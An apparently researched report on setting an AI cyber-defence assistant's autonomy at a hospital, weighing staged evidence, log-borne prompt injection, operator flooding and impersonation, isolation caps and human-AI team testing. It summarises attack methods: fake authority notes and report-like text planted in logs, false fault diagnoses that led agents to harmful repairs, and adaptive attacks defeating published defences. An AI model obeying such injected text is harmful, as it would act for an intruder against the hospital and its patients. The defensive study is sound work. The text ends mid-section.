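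Checks that filter out accidental false alarms do much less against staged ones. In the earlier example, the detector raised 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, and checking for an unfamiliar program raised the probability of an attack from 0.09 to 0.50. If the intruder guesses what the assistant checks and stages 100 more alarms, each with an unfamiliar program, then about 89 real alarms, 90 accidental ones and all 100 staged ones pass. The probability that a passing alarm is real falls to 0.32, which is still above the threshold of 0.25 for acting without asking, so the assistant isolates a server each time. More than a third of those isolations are ones the intruder wanted.

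*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an attacker who slightly distorts telemetry, the logs and measurements that a network produces about itself. An unconstrained automatic defence then wrongly detects data theft and responds to it. The paper's system makes fewer needless responses because it checks whether the signs of an attack fit together causally and has opposing policies test the proposed response. Its guarantees cover only distortions of limited size and assume that at least one trustworthy source of telemetry remains. At the hospital, that source might be traffic counts from a network switch the intruder doesn't control.

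Staged evidence does more harm when the assistant has more autonomy, because the assistant carries out the intruder's plan in seconds. Deferring to an analyst helps only if the analyst has evidence the intruder didn't write. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates intrusions, warns that an analyst may believe fabricated signs because the system's other findings are well supported.

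### Instructions hidden in the evidence

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. An assistant that reads logs is exposed to this attack because outsiders write parts of those logs. For example, anyone who tries to log in chooses the username that the log records.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to fix. SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, was a problem for years until programmers learned to separate commands from data so that a database could never run data as commands. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He calls such models "inherently confusable" and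 thinks nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested whether instructions hidden in security logs could mislead an AI assistant. They generated artificial logs, added instructions to the malicious entries, and had GPT-4o-mini classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. Each combination of attack, task and defence included 120 malicious entries. Blunt orders to ignore previous instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. False claims of authority, such as a note supposedly from the security team, succeeded for 68% of entries when the model had no protection. Labelling the log fields as untrusted data cut this to 15%, but the rate rose to 33% when the researchers also restricted the model to a few fixed answers.

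Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the structure of a finished report led to a misleading summary in 96% of cases without protection and 38% with fixed answers. The unprotected summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. Software that searched for the word "benign" would have missed them because they didn't call the attack harmless outright. The experiment used one small, older model that could not take actions, so the percentages probably don't apply to current assistants.

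In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. They wrote a false explanation of a fault, along with a harmful repair, into the telemetry and let the agent reach the wrong conclusion by itself. The agents chose the harmful repair in 90% of 180 trials across three applications, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for the more capable GPT-4.1. Ordinary hidden commands failed in every comparison trial, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of them.

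The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding accurate details from their own investigation, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied. A person who checked those details would find them correct and might approve the repair.

More autonomy makes hidden instructions more dangerous because the assistant can act on them before anyone checks them. Having the assistant ask the analyst first reduces the danger only if she reads the original records, because the attacker may also have influenced the assistant's summary.

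Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence that finds which parts of the telemetry outsiders can influence and removes the text in those parts before the agent reads it. In their experiments, it blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at repairs. The defence suits a repair agent, which seldom needs to know what an outsider typed, but a security assistant often needs that text because it may be the best evidence of an attack.

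### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences of language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*. For most of them, the original tests had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that those tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, whereas a real attacker studies the defence first and adapts.

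The methods all worked by repeatedly proposing an attack, scoring the result and keeping what worked. Some used reinforcement learning, some had a language model rewrite promising attempts, and others calculated which changes to the text would help. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording around the model's instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success |
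| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96%, against 2% in the original test |
| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
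| | MELON | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The automated search succeeded on 69% of a selected set of cases, and the human competitors as a group succeeded on all of them. A hospital therefore can't treat a product as safe just because automated tests failed to break it.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because each was tested differently. Some, such as RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, so they are less relevant to the hospital. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, and their automated search had access to each filter's confidence scores. An intruder at the hospital would usually get less feedback, though one who bought the same product could practise on it elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

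### The position in 2026

Models have since become harder to trick. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had largely stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks from a public human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker. Sixteen AI agents in eight teams shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In each scenario, they tried to make the target model take an action unrelated to its user's request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the target resisted every attempt when Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest model, ran the attack.

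| Target model | Resisted the first 150 attempts | Resisted all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted the first 150 attempts in every scenario. Its robustness therefore depended on which model was attacking, and attackers will get better models too. Anyone can download Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A hospital might prefer one of them to keep its records in the building, but it would then need much stronger protection around the model.

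The test probably overstates the danger to a complete product. The researchers switched off Google's protections outside the Gemini models, and most of the actions they asked for were harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse. In a smaller test that kept those protections on and used malicious goals, a version of the attack using GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. Because that test also changed the attacker and the tasks, it can't establish how much the protections helped.

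Stronger models reduce the risk but don't remove it, and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on hardening the model. David C recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do. The model's connections to other systems need protection too. Dotterrer and colleagues note that an attacker who controls a server using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to tools and data, can alter what an agent reads and which commands it sends.

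### Flooding the operator

An intruder can also waste the analyst's time. In the earlier queue model, raising the number of requests from 3 an hour to 5.5 lengthens the mean wait from 20 minutes to two hours. The extra requests cause this delay even if none of them fools her, because she still has to open each one.

Flooding the operator with requests works better when the assistant defers more, because the intruder can use each additional question to occupy her. More autonomy shortens the queue, but the intruder may want the assistant to have more autonomy. The hospital might give the assistant more authority when five requests are waiting, or let it isolate a server after 20 minutes without a reply. An intruder who knows those rules can flood the queue until the assistant gains authority, then fake the signs that make it disconnect the ward.

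The same mistake can affect the threshold for acting without asking. If a night of false requests leads the analyst to reject half of the necessary isolations instead of one in twenty, the threshold falls from 0.25 to about 0.06. Lowering it is correct when no one is manipulating the requests, because an unreliable analyst is a reason to rely more on the assistant. But here, the lower threshold makes it easier for the intruder to trigger isolations.

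Besides merging related requests, the hospital can limit how many requests one source can have in the queue. It can also keep a separate queue for a few serious events, such as an attempt to delete the backups. The risk of flooding is another reason to allow the assistant only small additional actions on its own when the queue is overloaded.

### Impersonating the operator

An intruder who takes over the analyst's account can exploit the assistant's obedience to approve harmful actions, reject necessary ones or switch the defence off. The more the assistant defers to the account, the more harm the intruder can do. In the off-switch game, waiting for a decision is useful because the assistant learns what the human wants, but it can't learn what the analyst wants from an impostor's decision.

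Giving the assistant more autonomy only partly protects a hospital against an attacker who has taken over the night analyst's account. If the assistant can isolate an infected machine without asking, the attacker can't stop it by withholding approval. But if the account can also change the assistant's permissions, the attacker can restrict them first. The hospital should therefore let the night analyst decide individual cases but require a second person's approval to change the assistant's permissions.

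The assistant should also accept commands only through an authenticated channel, never from text it reads. An attacker can impersonate someone with authority without stealing a password by writing false claims of authority into the logs, a method that worked very well in Pandey and Bhujang's classification test.

### Staying below the threshold

A patient intruder can avoid triggering the assistant. The hospital's play for the file server starts when the server contacts more than 200 machines in five minutes. An intruder who contacts 20 every five minutes reaches 240 in an hour without starting it. Counting new connections over a whole day would catch that intruder. A slower one could still avoid detection but would need days, which gives people more time to notice.

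Neither more autonomy nor more deference reliably solves this problem. More autonomy makes it worse if the assistant may close alerts alone, because then nobody sees the small signs, but autonomy helps if the assistant can place short blocks on weak evidence. Asking the analyst about weaker signs also helps, but it makes it easier for an intruder to flood her with questions.

Random checks help because the intruder can't predict them. If a reviewer checks 2% of closed alerts at random and an intrusion produces 50 of them, the reviewer has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one, but still has to recognise it as part of an intrusion.

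### Confirmation over a separate channel

Confirming an order over a second channel makes it harder for an attacker to impersonate the analyst. Before the assistant wipes a server or lifts a block, for example, it could call her on a number registered in advance and read out the exact action for her to confirm. The second channel has to be independent, because if her phone app and her console use the same single sign-on account, an attacker who steals that login can get into both.

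Confirming requests through a second channel does not protect against staging, because the real analyst may confirm a false picture. It also makes flooding easier. If confirmation adds two minutes to each ten-minute decision, the analyst can clear five requests an hour instead of six. The mean delay then rises from 20 minutes to 30 when three requests arrive an hour, and from 40 minutes to two hours when 4.5 arrive. The hospital should reserve the second channel for actions that would help an intruder most.

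### Authority to tighten but not loosen

One-way authority lets the assistant add protection but not remove it. The assistant may block a connection or disable an account, but only a person may reverse either step. This rule could have stopped all three kinds of harmful repair in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments, because each weakened the system by adding an untrusted source of software, returning to a version with known flaws, or relaxing a security setting.

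Letting the assistant tighten defenses but not loosen them on its own works only if separate software judges each command by its effect. In one trial, a false diagnosis presented an untrusted source as part of a routine upgrade, and an assistant that believed the diagnosis would also have classified the change as tightening. Closing an alert should count as loosening too, so the assistant could raise an alert's priority but not dismiss it. At a hospital with one analyst at night, applying that rule to every alert would leave her with more alerts than she could handle, even if no intruder were adding to them. The hospital could instead let fixed rules close familiar, low-risk alerts and include those in the random checks.

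One-way authority doesn't protect against staged attacks, because disconnecting a healthy server counts as tightening. Restrictions can also build up until the hospital barely functions. Automatic expiry limits this buildup, and it is compatible with the rule if a person set the time limit beforehand and the assistant can't shorten it.

David C relays a stricter principle that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's text could then not isolate the hospital's servers, because the stranger has no right to do so. Taken literally, this would rule out autonomous containment based on logs, since logs can contain strangers' text. As a compromise, one model could read the logs and pass on only a few fixed facts, which ordinary software checks before it acts. This blocks commands hidden in the logs,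 but the facts can still be wrong, as the 33% error rate with fixed answers suggests.

### A cap on isolations

A cap on unapproved actions limits the damage when the other defences fail. Suppose the assistant may isolate at most three machines an hour without approval, and each wrong isolation does 20 points of damage. An attacker who stages signs of compromise can then trick it into causing at most 3 × 20 = 60 points of damage an hour, however convincing those signs are.

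The cap also slows the response to a real attack. In this invented case, ransomware infects 12 more machines an hour, and each does 1.5 points of damage a minute until the assistant isolates it. The isolations are evenly spaced, and correct ones do no damage.

| Isolations allowed per hour | Most damage from staging in an hour | Infected machines still connected after an hour | Damage they do in that hour |
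|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 405 |
| 6 | 120 | 6 | 270 |
| 12 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with a cap of 12, a cap of three saves 180 points in an hour when the signs of attack are staged and loses 405 in an hour when the attack is real. If these are the only two possibilities, the higher cap is better when the probability of a real attack is above about 0.31. Real ransomware may spread faster as it infects more machines, which would favour the higher cap. If the attack infected only two machines an hour, a cap of three would lose no points relative to a cap of 12.

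The limit of 60 points assumes that each isolation does 20 points of harm, but an intruder will choose the most harmful ones. Isolating three servers used by intensive care, at 400 points each, would do 1,200 points of harm. The hospital should therefore cap the total estimated harm as well as the number of machines isolated. With a cap of 60 points an hour, the assistant could isolate three ordinary servers but would have to ask before isolating one that intensive care uses.

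An intruder could also use up the cap with staged attacks and then start the real one. When the assistant reaches the cap, it should call a second person and continue with short blocks that don't count towards the cap. It could also reserve one isolation for an event that separate software has confirmed. The analyst needs to be able to raise the cap during a real outbreak, and the second channel is a good way to do this because raising the cap loosens a safeguard.

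## Measuring the human and the assistant together

A cap on isolations or a second channel changes how the analyst and the assistant work together, and testing either one alone would miss the effect. The hospital needs three scores, all measured on the same cases. H is the analyst's score alone, A is the assistant's score alone, and J, the joint performance, is their score together.

J − H shows whether the analyst improves with the assistant's help, and researchers call a positive value augmentation. J − max(H, A) shows whether the pair beats its better member. A positive value here is synergy, or complementarity, which *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines as a human–AI team outperforming both humans alone and AI alone.

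*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which the two measures give different results. People did two tasks with advice from software that was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | H | A | J | J − H | J − max(H, A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

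A vendor could truthfully advertise the hotel result as a 14-point improvement, even though the software did better on its own. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

If the hospital requires a person to approve every isolation, it can use J − H, the difference between people's performance with and without the assistant, to judge whether the assistant is worth having. If it is considering letting the assistant act alone, it also has to compare J with A, the assistant's performance on its own. The Cloud Security Alliance's study of 148 analysts measured J − H but not A, so it can't show whether the analysts improved on the assistant's own work.

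### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the scores' standard deviation, a measure of their spread, and corrects for small samples. A g of 0.5 means that one group did better by half a standard deviation. A later analysis in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, such as language models, and shares almost no studies with the earlier one.

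| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| J − H | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| J − max(H, A) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons behind J − max(H, A) | 370 | 171 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than alone, but on average the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The 2026 result gives little support to the idea that this shortfall is disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its 2022–23 studies, which might have been a sign that it was.

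The 2024 averages combine very different results, depending on whether the human or the AI was better at the task. When the human alone beat the AI alone, the pair beat both, with a g of +0.46. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Results also varied by type of task. Choosing from a fixed set of options produced a loss of 0.27, while creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, produced a gain of 0.19 that was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Deciding whether to isolate the file server is a choice among a few options, so it is the type of task that showed a loss.

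More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis gave advice and left the final decision to a person. The evidence therefore concerns something like level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with very little on veto windows or assistants that act first. Most experiments also had the person and the AI each make the whole decision. Only three divided the task between them in advance, and the average gain in those three, 0.22, was again indistinguishable from zero.

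By 2026 there was more evidence on dividing the work, and pairs in which the human and the AI handled different parts of the task did better on both measures. This fits the earlier example, in which giving malware alerts to the model and odd server traffic to the analyst cut errors from 84 to 44. But experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

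The 2026 analysis also needs some caution because AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, not a formal reliability study, and had a model from a different family check more. The studies also vary enormously, so the average of −0.35 is a poor prediction for any single workplace. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians using language models and also found that the pair did not consistently beat the AI alone.

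J − max(H, A) also makes the pair look slightly worse than it is when the analyst and the assistant are equally good, because chance will put one of them ahead in any test and the pair is compared with that lucky score. A hospital can avoid this by using one set of cases to find the better member and a fresh set to compare that member with the pair.

### Whether people get to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a more hopeful reading of the 2024 data. They reviewed all 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on their answers. Those conditions give people little chance to find out when the AI is reliable.

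Ten of the 74 studies gave such feedback. Their average synergy was +0.12, compared with −0.17 in conditions without feedback, though neither figure differed clearly from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI explained its answers. Explanations with feedback were associated with a synergy of +0.30, which was also uncertain, and explanations without feedback with a clear loss of 0.31. This is plausibly because an explanation sounds convincing whether or not it is right, so people need to find out how one case ended before they can judge the next. But none of the studies varied only feedback, so other differences between them could explain the pattern.

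The hospital's analyst gets very little feedback of this kind. If she approves an isolation at 02:30 and goes home at 07:00, the day team may find at noon that the cause was a backup job, and she may never hear about it. Sending her the outcome of every case she decided would take a few minutes a day. Server isolations happen perhaps three times a year, which is too rare for feedback to teach her much, so the hospital would need practice cases with known answers.

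### The nurse experiment

A human and an AI can perform well together on average and still do very badly whenever the AI is wrong. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University developed joint activity testing to find such weaknesses. The method measures how the human and machine perform together as the work gets harder, so that testers can predict how the pair would cope with situations they didn't test (Morey and Rayo, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*). Testers plot performance against difficulty and look for brittleness, the point at which performance collapses (Ohio State University licensing page, *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*).

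Their largest published test, in 2025, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases on a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. There were four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations that marked the data relevant to the patient's condition
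- both the prediction and the annotations

The AI only advised. It never called a doctor or changed a treatment, and each participant gave the final rating.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), though the researchers' own article gives the scale as 1 to 10. Participants scored well by reporting high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. The results are percentage changes in how well people separated the two groups, relative to their performance without AI.

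Judgement can get more than 100% worse. Suppose that a nurse working without help rates her worry at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8. A 110% loss would turn it into −0.3, so she would be slightly more worried about the other patients than about the emergencies.

Morey, Rayo and Woods report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that judgement improved by 53% to 67% when the predictions were most correct and worsened by 96% to 120% when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions changed little. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect of the annotations.

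When nurses saw misleading predictions from the algorithm, they got some cases wrong that they found easy without it. The nurses and the algorithm had seemed well suited to each other because the algorithm struggled with these cases and the nurses could handle them alone. The researchers' follow-up analysis suggests that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones, and that the predictions changed how they thought about the patient. The researchers don't think participants were lazy or had decided to let the AI judge for them. This problem is subtler than the automation bias of an analyst who sees contrary evidence and ignores it.

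The experiment was unusually large for the group, whose other projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants. But most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would do, even though the analysis accounted for clinical experience. Participants also had no real patient to examine or colleague to ask. The percentages compare J with H, so they don't show whether a misled nurse still did better than the algorithm would have done alone. The hospital needs that comparison before it lets an assistant act without asking.

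The result suggests a change to the report that the hospital's assistant sends to the analyst's phone. It includes the line "Estimated probability of an attack: 0.30", and she may give that number more weight than all the evidence around it. The hospital could show her the evidence first, ask for her own estimate, and only then display the assistant's. A joint test could measure whether this helps.

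### Why an average misleads under attack

Suppose help from the assistant improves the analyst's judgement by 60 when the assistant is right and worsens it by 110 when the assistant is wrong. These round numbers lie within the ranges from the nurse experiment, but applying them to a security analyst is only an illustration. If the assistant is wrong in a share q of cases, the average change is

60(1 − q) − 110q = 60 − 170q

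| Share of cases in which the assistant is wrong | Average change in the analyst's judgement |
|---|---|
| 5% | +51.5 |
| 20% | +26 |
| 35% | +0.5 |
| 40% | −8 |
| 90% | −93 |

The assistant looks excellent at 5%, but its help is worthless at about 35%. The calculation is too simple in one respect, because it uses only the results for the most correct and most misleading predictions.

Like the assistant's other error rates, q can rise sharply during an attack. Suppose the assistant is wrong in 5% of cases on 355 nights of the year, and in 90% on the other ten because an intruder plants evidence to mislead it. The average over the whole year is still about +47.5, so the assistant would look helpful in an annual review, even though the analyst would have done better without it on all ten nights of attack.

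That average also gives every night equal weight. If a night of attack counts for more than about 20 ordinary nights, the assistant's help does more harm than good over the year. A weight of that size is plausible, because in the threshold calculation an unstopped attack did 25 times as much harm as a wrong isolation.

The remedy is to report results separately for cases where the assistant is right, mediocre or wrong. The hospital can then combine the results based on the share of wrong cases it wants to plan for, and change that share without repeating the test.

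### Experiments in cyber defence

Few experiments in cyber defence measure all three scores. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues measured H and A under unusually realistic conditions in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026). They built a network of 37 virtual machines with simulated staff who sent emails and opened files. Automated attack software then had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. The defender could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

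The defender's loss grew with every machine the attacker controlled and every machine the defender took out of service. The researchers ran 134 episodes, about 30 for each automated defender. They also had five people with log analysis experience do the same job, two against an attacker that explored widely and three against one that took a direct route. The table shows average losses with the simulated staff at work, so lower is better.

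| Defender | Exploring attacker: total loss | Part caused by the defence | Direct attacker: total loss | Part caused by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Trained agent | 14,270 | 12,456 | 13,205 | 11,770 |
| Agent trained with some false and missing alerts | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
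| People | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 |

The automated defenders stopped intrusions about as well as the people did, and sometimes better, but they disrupted the network far more because they reacted to false alerts. Adding errors to the training data helped a lot, which supports the earlier point that an agent becomes overconfident when its training simulator leaves out harmless anomalies.

Against the direct attacker, doing nothing scored about as well as having a skilled person defend the network. That result depends on the ratings the designers gave each machine, which put a heavy penalty on downtime and a fairly light one on this intrusion. The human averages are also rough, because each group had only two or three people.

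People did much better than the agents on this task, and in the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone on tasks where people were better. But Nyberg and colleagues did not test people and agents working together. An operator might use the agent's proposals to spot intrusions sooner, or might spend two hours rejecting bad ones.

Cleotilde Gonzalez's group at Carnegie Mellon University also studies people and software on the same defensive tasks. *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) provides a measure of human performance (H) from games in which people defend against simulated attackers. For *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, Du, Prebot and Gonzalez built a software defender (A) that decides as people are thought to, by recalling what happened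 in similar situations, and compared its choices with those of human defenders.

Software that imitates human defenders could stand in for the analyst in early tests. A hospital could run it with the assistant thousands of times overnight and reserve real analysts for the few designs that look promising. The software would need to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their decisions, and in particular to be misled by a confident assistant about as often as a person is. Showing that it performs like people who defend alone would not establish that it responds to an assistant as they would.

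Blakely, Billings and colleagues tested J at NATO's 2022 Cyber Coalition exercise in Estonia, as described in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*. Six teams defended networks that depended on a simulated local power grid while trying to stop the other teams from defending theirs. Three randomly chosen teams received a prototype defensive agent. The researchers measured how long each team's systems stayed up and asked the teams for their own assessments.

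Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than most, but it included only six teams. Even if all three teams with the agent had finished ahead of all three without it, luck alone would produce that result one time in 20. People's own estimates of how much AI helps them also need checking. Morey, Rayo and Woods cite a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have changed since then, but people's impressions may be no more reliable.

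Security competitions, in which teams solve puzzles by finding and exploiting flaws, provide some numbers on autonomy. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) covers a 2025 competition in which 17 teams that kept a human in the loop solved 2.7 challenges on average, two teams using agents solved 5.5, and three using a hybrid approach solved 7.7. The last two groups are tiny, and the paper acknowledges that they may have had more experience or put in more effort. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a better design, in which 41 people worked with an AI assistant while autonomous agents attempted the same new challenges, so J and A come from the same puzzles.

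The file server decision is difficult because a mistake could leave a ward without its records. Even a well-designed competition leaves out that risk, since a wrong guess at a puzzle wastes only a few minutes. High autonomy should therefore look better in a competition than it would in a hospital.

### A test that could set the level

The hospital wants to know which level of autonomy gives the best joint performance, so it has to measure J at several levels. Researchers in other fields have made this kind of comparison. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams at checking whether other researchers could reproduce published social science. AI-led teams did worst, and a study that compared only teams with and without AI would have missed the difference between assisting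 and leading.

For the file server, testers could proceed as follows.

1. Build a copy of part of the hospital's network and prepare pairs of cases that look alike at first. One of each pair is a real attack, and the other is harmless, like the backup job that moved to 02:10.
2. Prepare three versions of the assistant's output for each case. In the right version it reaches the correct conclusion, in the mediocre version it is unsure, and in the wrong version it is confidently mistaken. The wrong version has to include missed attacks as well as false alarms.
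3. Run the cases with the analyst alone, with an assistant that asks first (level 5), with a four-minute veto window (level 6) and with an assistant that acts and then informs her (level 7). Run the assistant alone too.
4. Rotate the cases, so that different analysts meet the same attack at different levels. An analyst who has already seen it at level 5 would recognise it at level 7.
5. Score the loss in points, the time until the attack is contained, and recovery from the assistant's mistakes.

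Recovery from mistakes needs its own measurements, such as how often the analyst notices a mistake, how long she takes to notice it, and how long it takes to undo all its effects. Without them, an arrangement that prevents most mistakes but leaves her unable to fix the rest could look safe. How far the ward's service falls and how quickly it returns are measures of resilience.

*Bounded Reasoning* (2026) is a small-scale example of scoring people alone, people with a model's advice, and automated defenders. In the study, 80 people recruited online defended a six-node network for 40 rounds. The only difference between the two human groups was that one also saw a model's estimates of how an attack might move. Automated defenders played on the same network for the same number of rounds. The design can't yet be used to set a level of autonomy, because neither human group received deliberately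 misleading estimates and the person always made the final choice.

Suppose the hospital's test gives these average losses per case, in the points used earlier. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Assistant right | Assistant mediocre | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Level 5, asks first | 14 | 26 | 50 |
| Level 6, four-minute veto window | 9 | 27 | 65 |
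| Level 7, acts and then informs | 6 | 30 | 90 |

On an ordinary night the assistant might be right in 80% of cases, mediocre in 15% and wrong in 5%. When an intruder is trying to mislead it, the shares might be 40%, 20% and 40%. Weighting the table by those shares gives the expected loss in each case.

| Arrangement | Ordinary night | Night with a deceptive intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 30.0 | 30.0 |
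| Level 5 | 17.6 | 30.8 |
| Level 6 | 14.5 | 35.0 |
| Level 7 | 13.8 | 44.4 |

Level 7 is best on ordinary nights, but the ranking reverses when an intruder is deceiving the assistant, which makes level 7 the worst. Level 7 has the lowest expected loss if deception makes up less than about 7% of cases, level 6 if it makes up between 7% and 42%, and level 5 if it makes up between 42% and 94%. Above 94%, the analyst does best alone. The hospital doesn't know its true share of deception cases, but it only has to decide which of these ranges is believable, and a small change in that judgement seldom changes which level is best.

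The table would also show where to spend money. Under level 6, most of the loss on a deceptive night comes from the cases the assistant gets wrong (0.4 × 65 = 26 of the 35 points). If a better display cut the loss in those cases from 65 to 45, the total would fall to 27, below the figure for the analyst alone. Making the assistant slightly better in the cases it gets right would achieve much less.

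### What such a test costs

Testing three versions of the assistant's output at each of three levels, plus the analyst alone, gives ten combinations. If each case takes 20 minutes, one analyst needs three hours and 20 minutes to see each combination once, and 12 analysts need 40 hours in total. Building the network and writing convincing cases would probably take much longer. Morey, Rayo and Woods admit that joint testing is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of an algorithm, and that it requires expertise to plan.

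Forty hours would still give rough answers. Suppose analysts reject 80% of wrong isolations at one level and 50% at another. A test needs about 39 independent decisions at each level to have a four-in-five chance of detecting even that large a difference by the usual statistical standard. A hospital with six analysts can't provide that many. Several hospitals that use the same assistant could pool their results, or an insurer or health service could pay for one test for all of them.

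The proportion of wrong cases is harder to get right. In the design above, the assistant is wrong a third of the time, so analysts will soon become suspicious and perform better than they would after eight quiet months. An error rate of one in 20 would be more realistic, but an analyst would have to work through 100 cases, or about 33 hours, to meet five wrong ones. It would take less extra time to slip occasional test cases into ordinary shifts, on a system that records the analyst's decision without disconnecting anything. Staff should know that such drills happen, but not when.

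Results also go out of date. Replacing the model can change how readily the assistant acts, as the comparison of GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano showed, and analysts may lose skills as they practise less. The hospital would need to repeat a short version of the test after each major update and perhaps once a year. A fix can introduce a new fault, and no set of cases covers everything, so fixing every fault a test reveals is not enough. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend using tests mainly to help people recognise and recover from failures.

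The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) likewise calls for analysis, design and testing that prepare human–AI teams for abnormal situations. But prepared cases can cover only the situations somebody thought of, and a real intruder adapts, as the attacks on 12 published defences showed. At least some of the cases should therefore come from a skilled attacker who has studied the assistant and can change the plan during the test. Because no two of these attacks will be the same, the results will be harder to compare between levels. A hospital could use the prepared cases to choose a level and the human attacker to look for reasons to lower it.

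## Measuring resilience

Prepared cases show how well the analyst and the assistant decide, but the hospital also has to keep treating patients during an attack. Resilience is the capacity to keep working under disruption, recover from it and adapt to what nobody foresaw. Engineers can measure recovery fairly well, but adaptation is much harder to measure. A hospital that recovers quickly from the attacks it planned for may still collapse during an unexpected one.

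### Lost service

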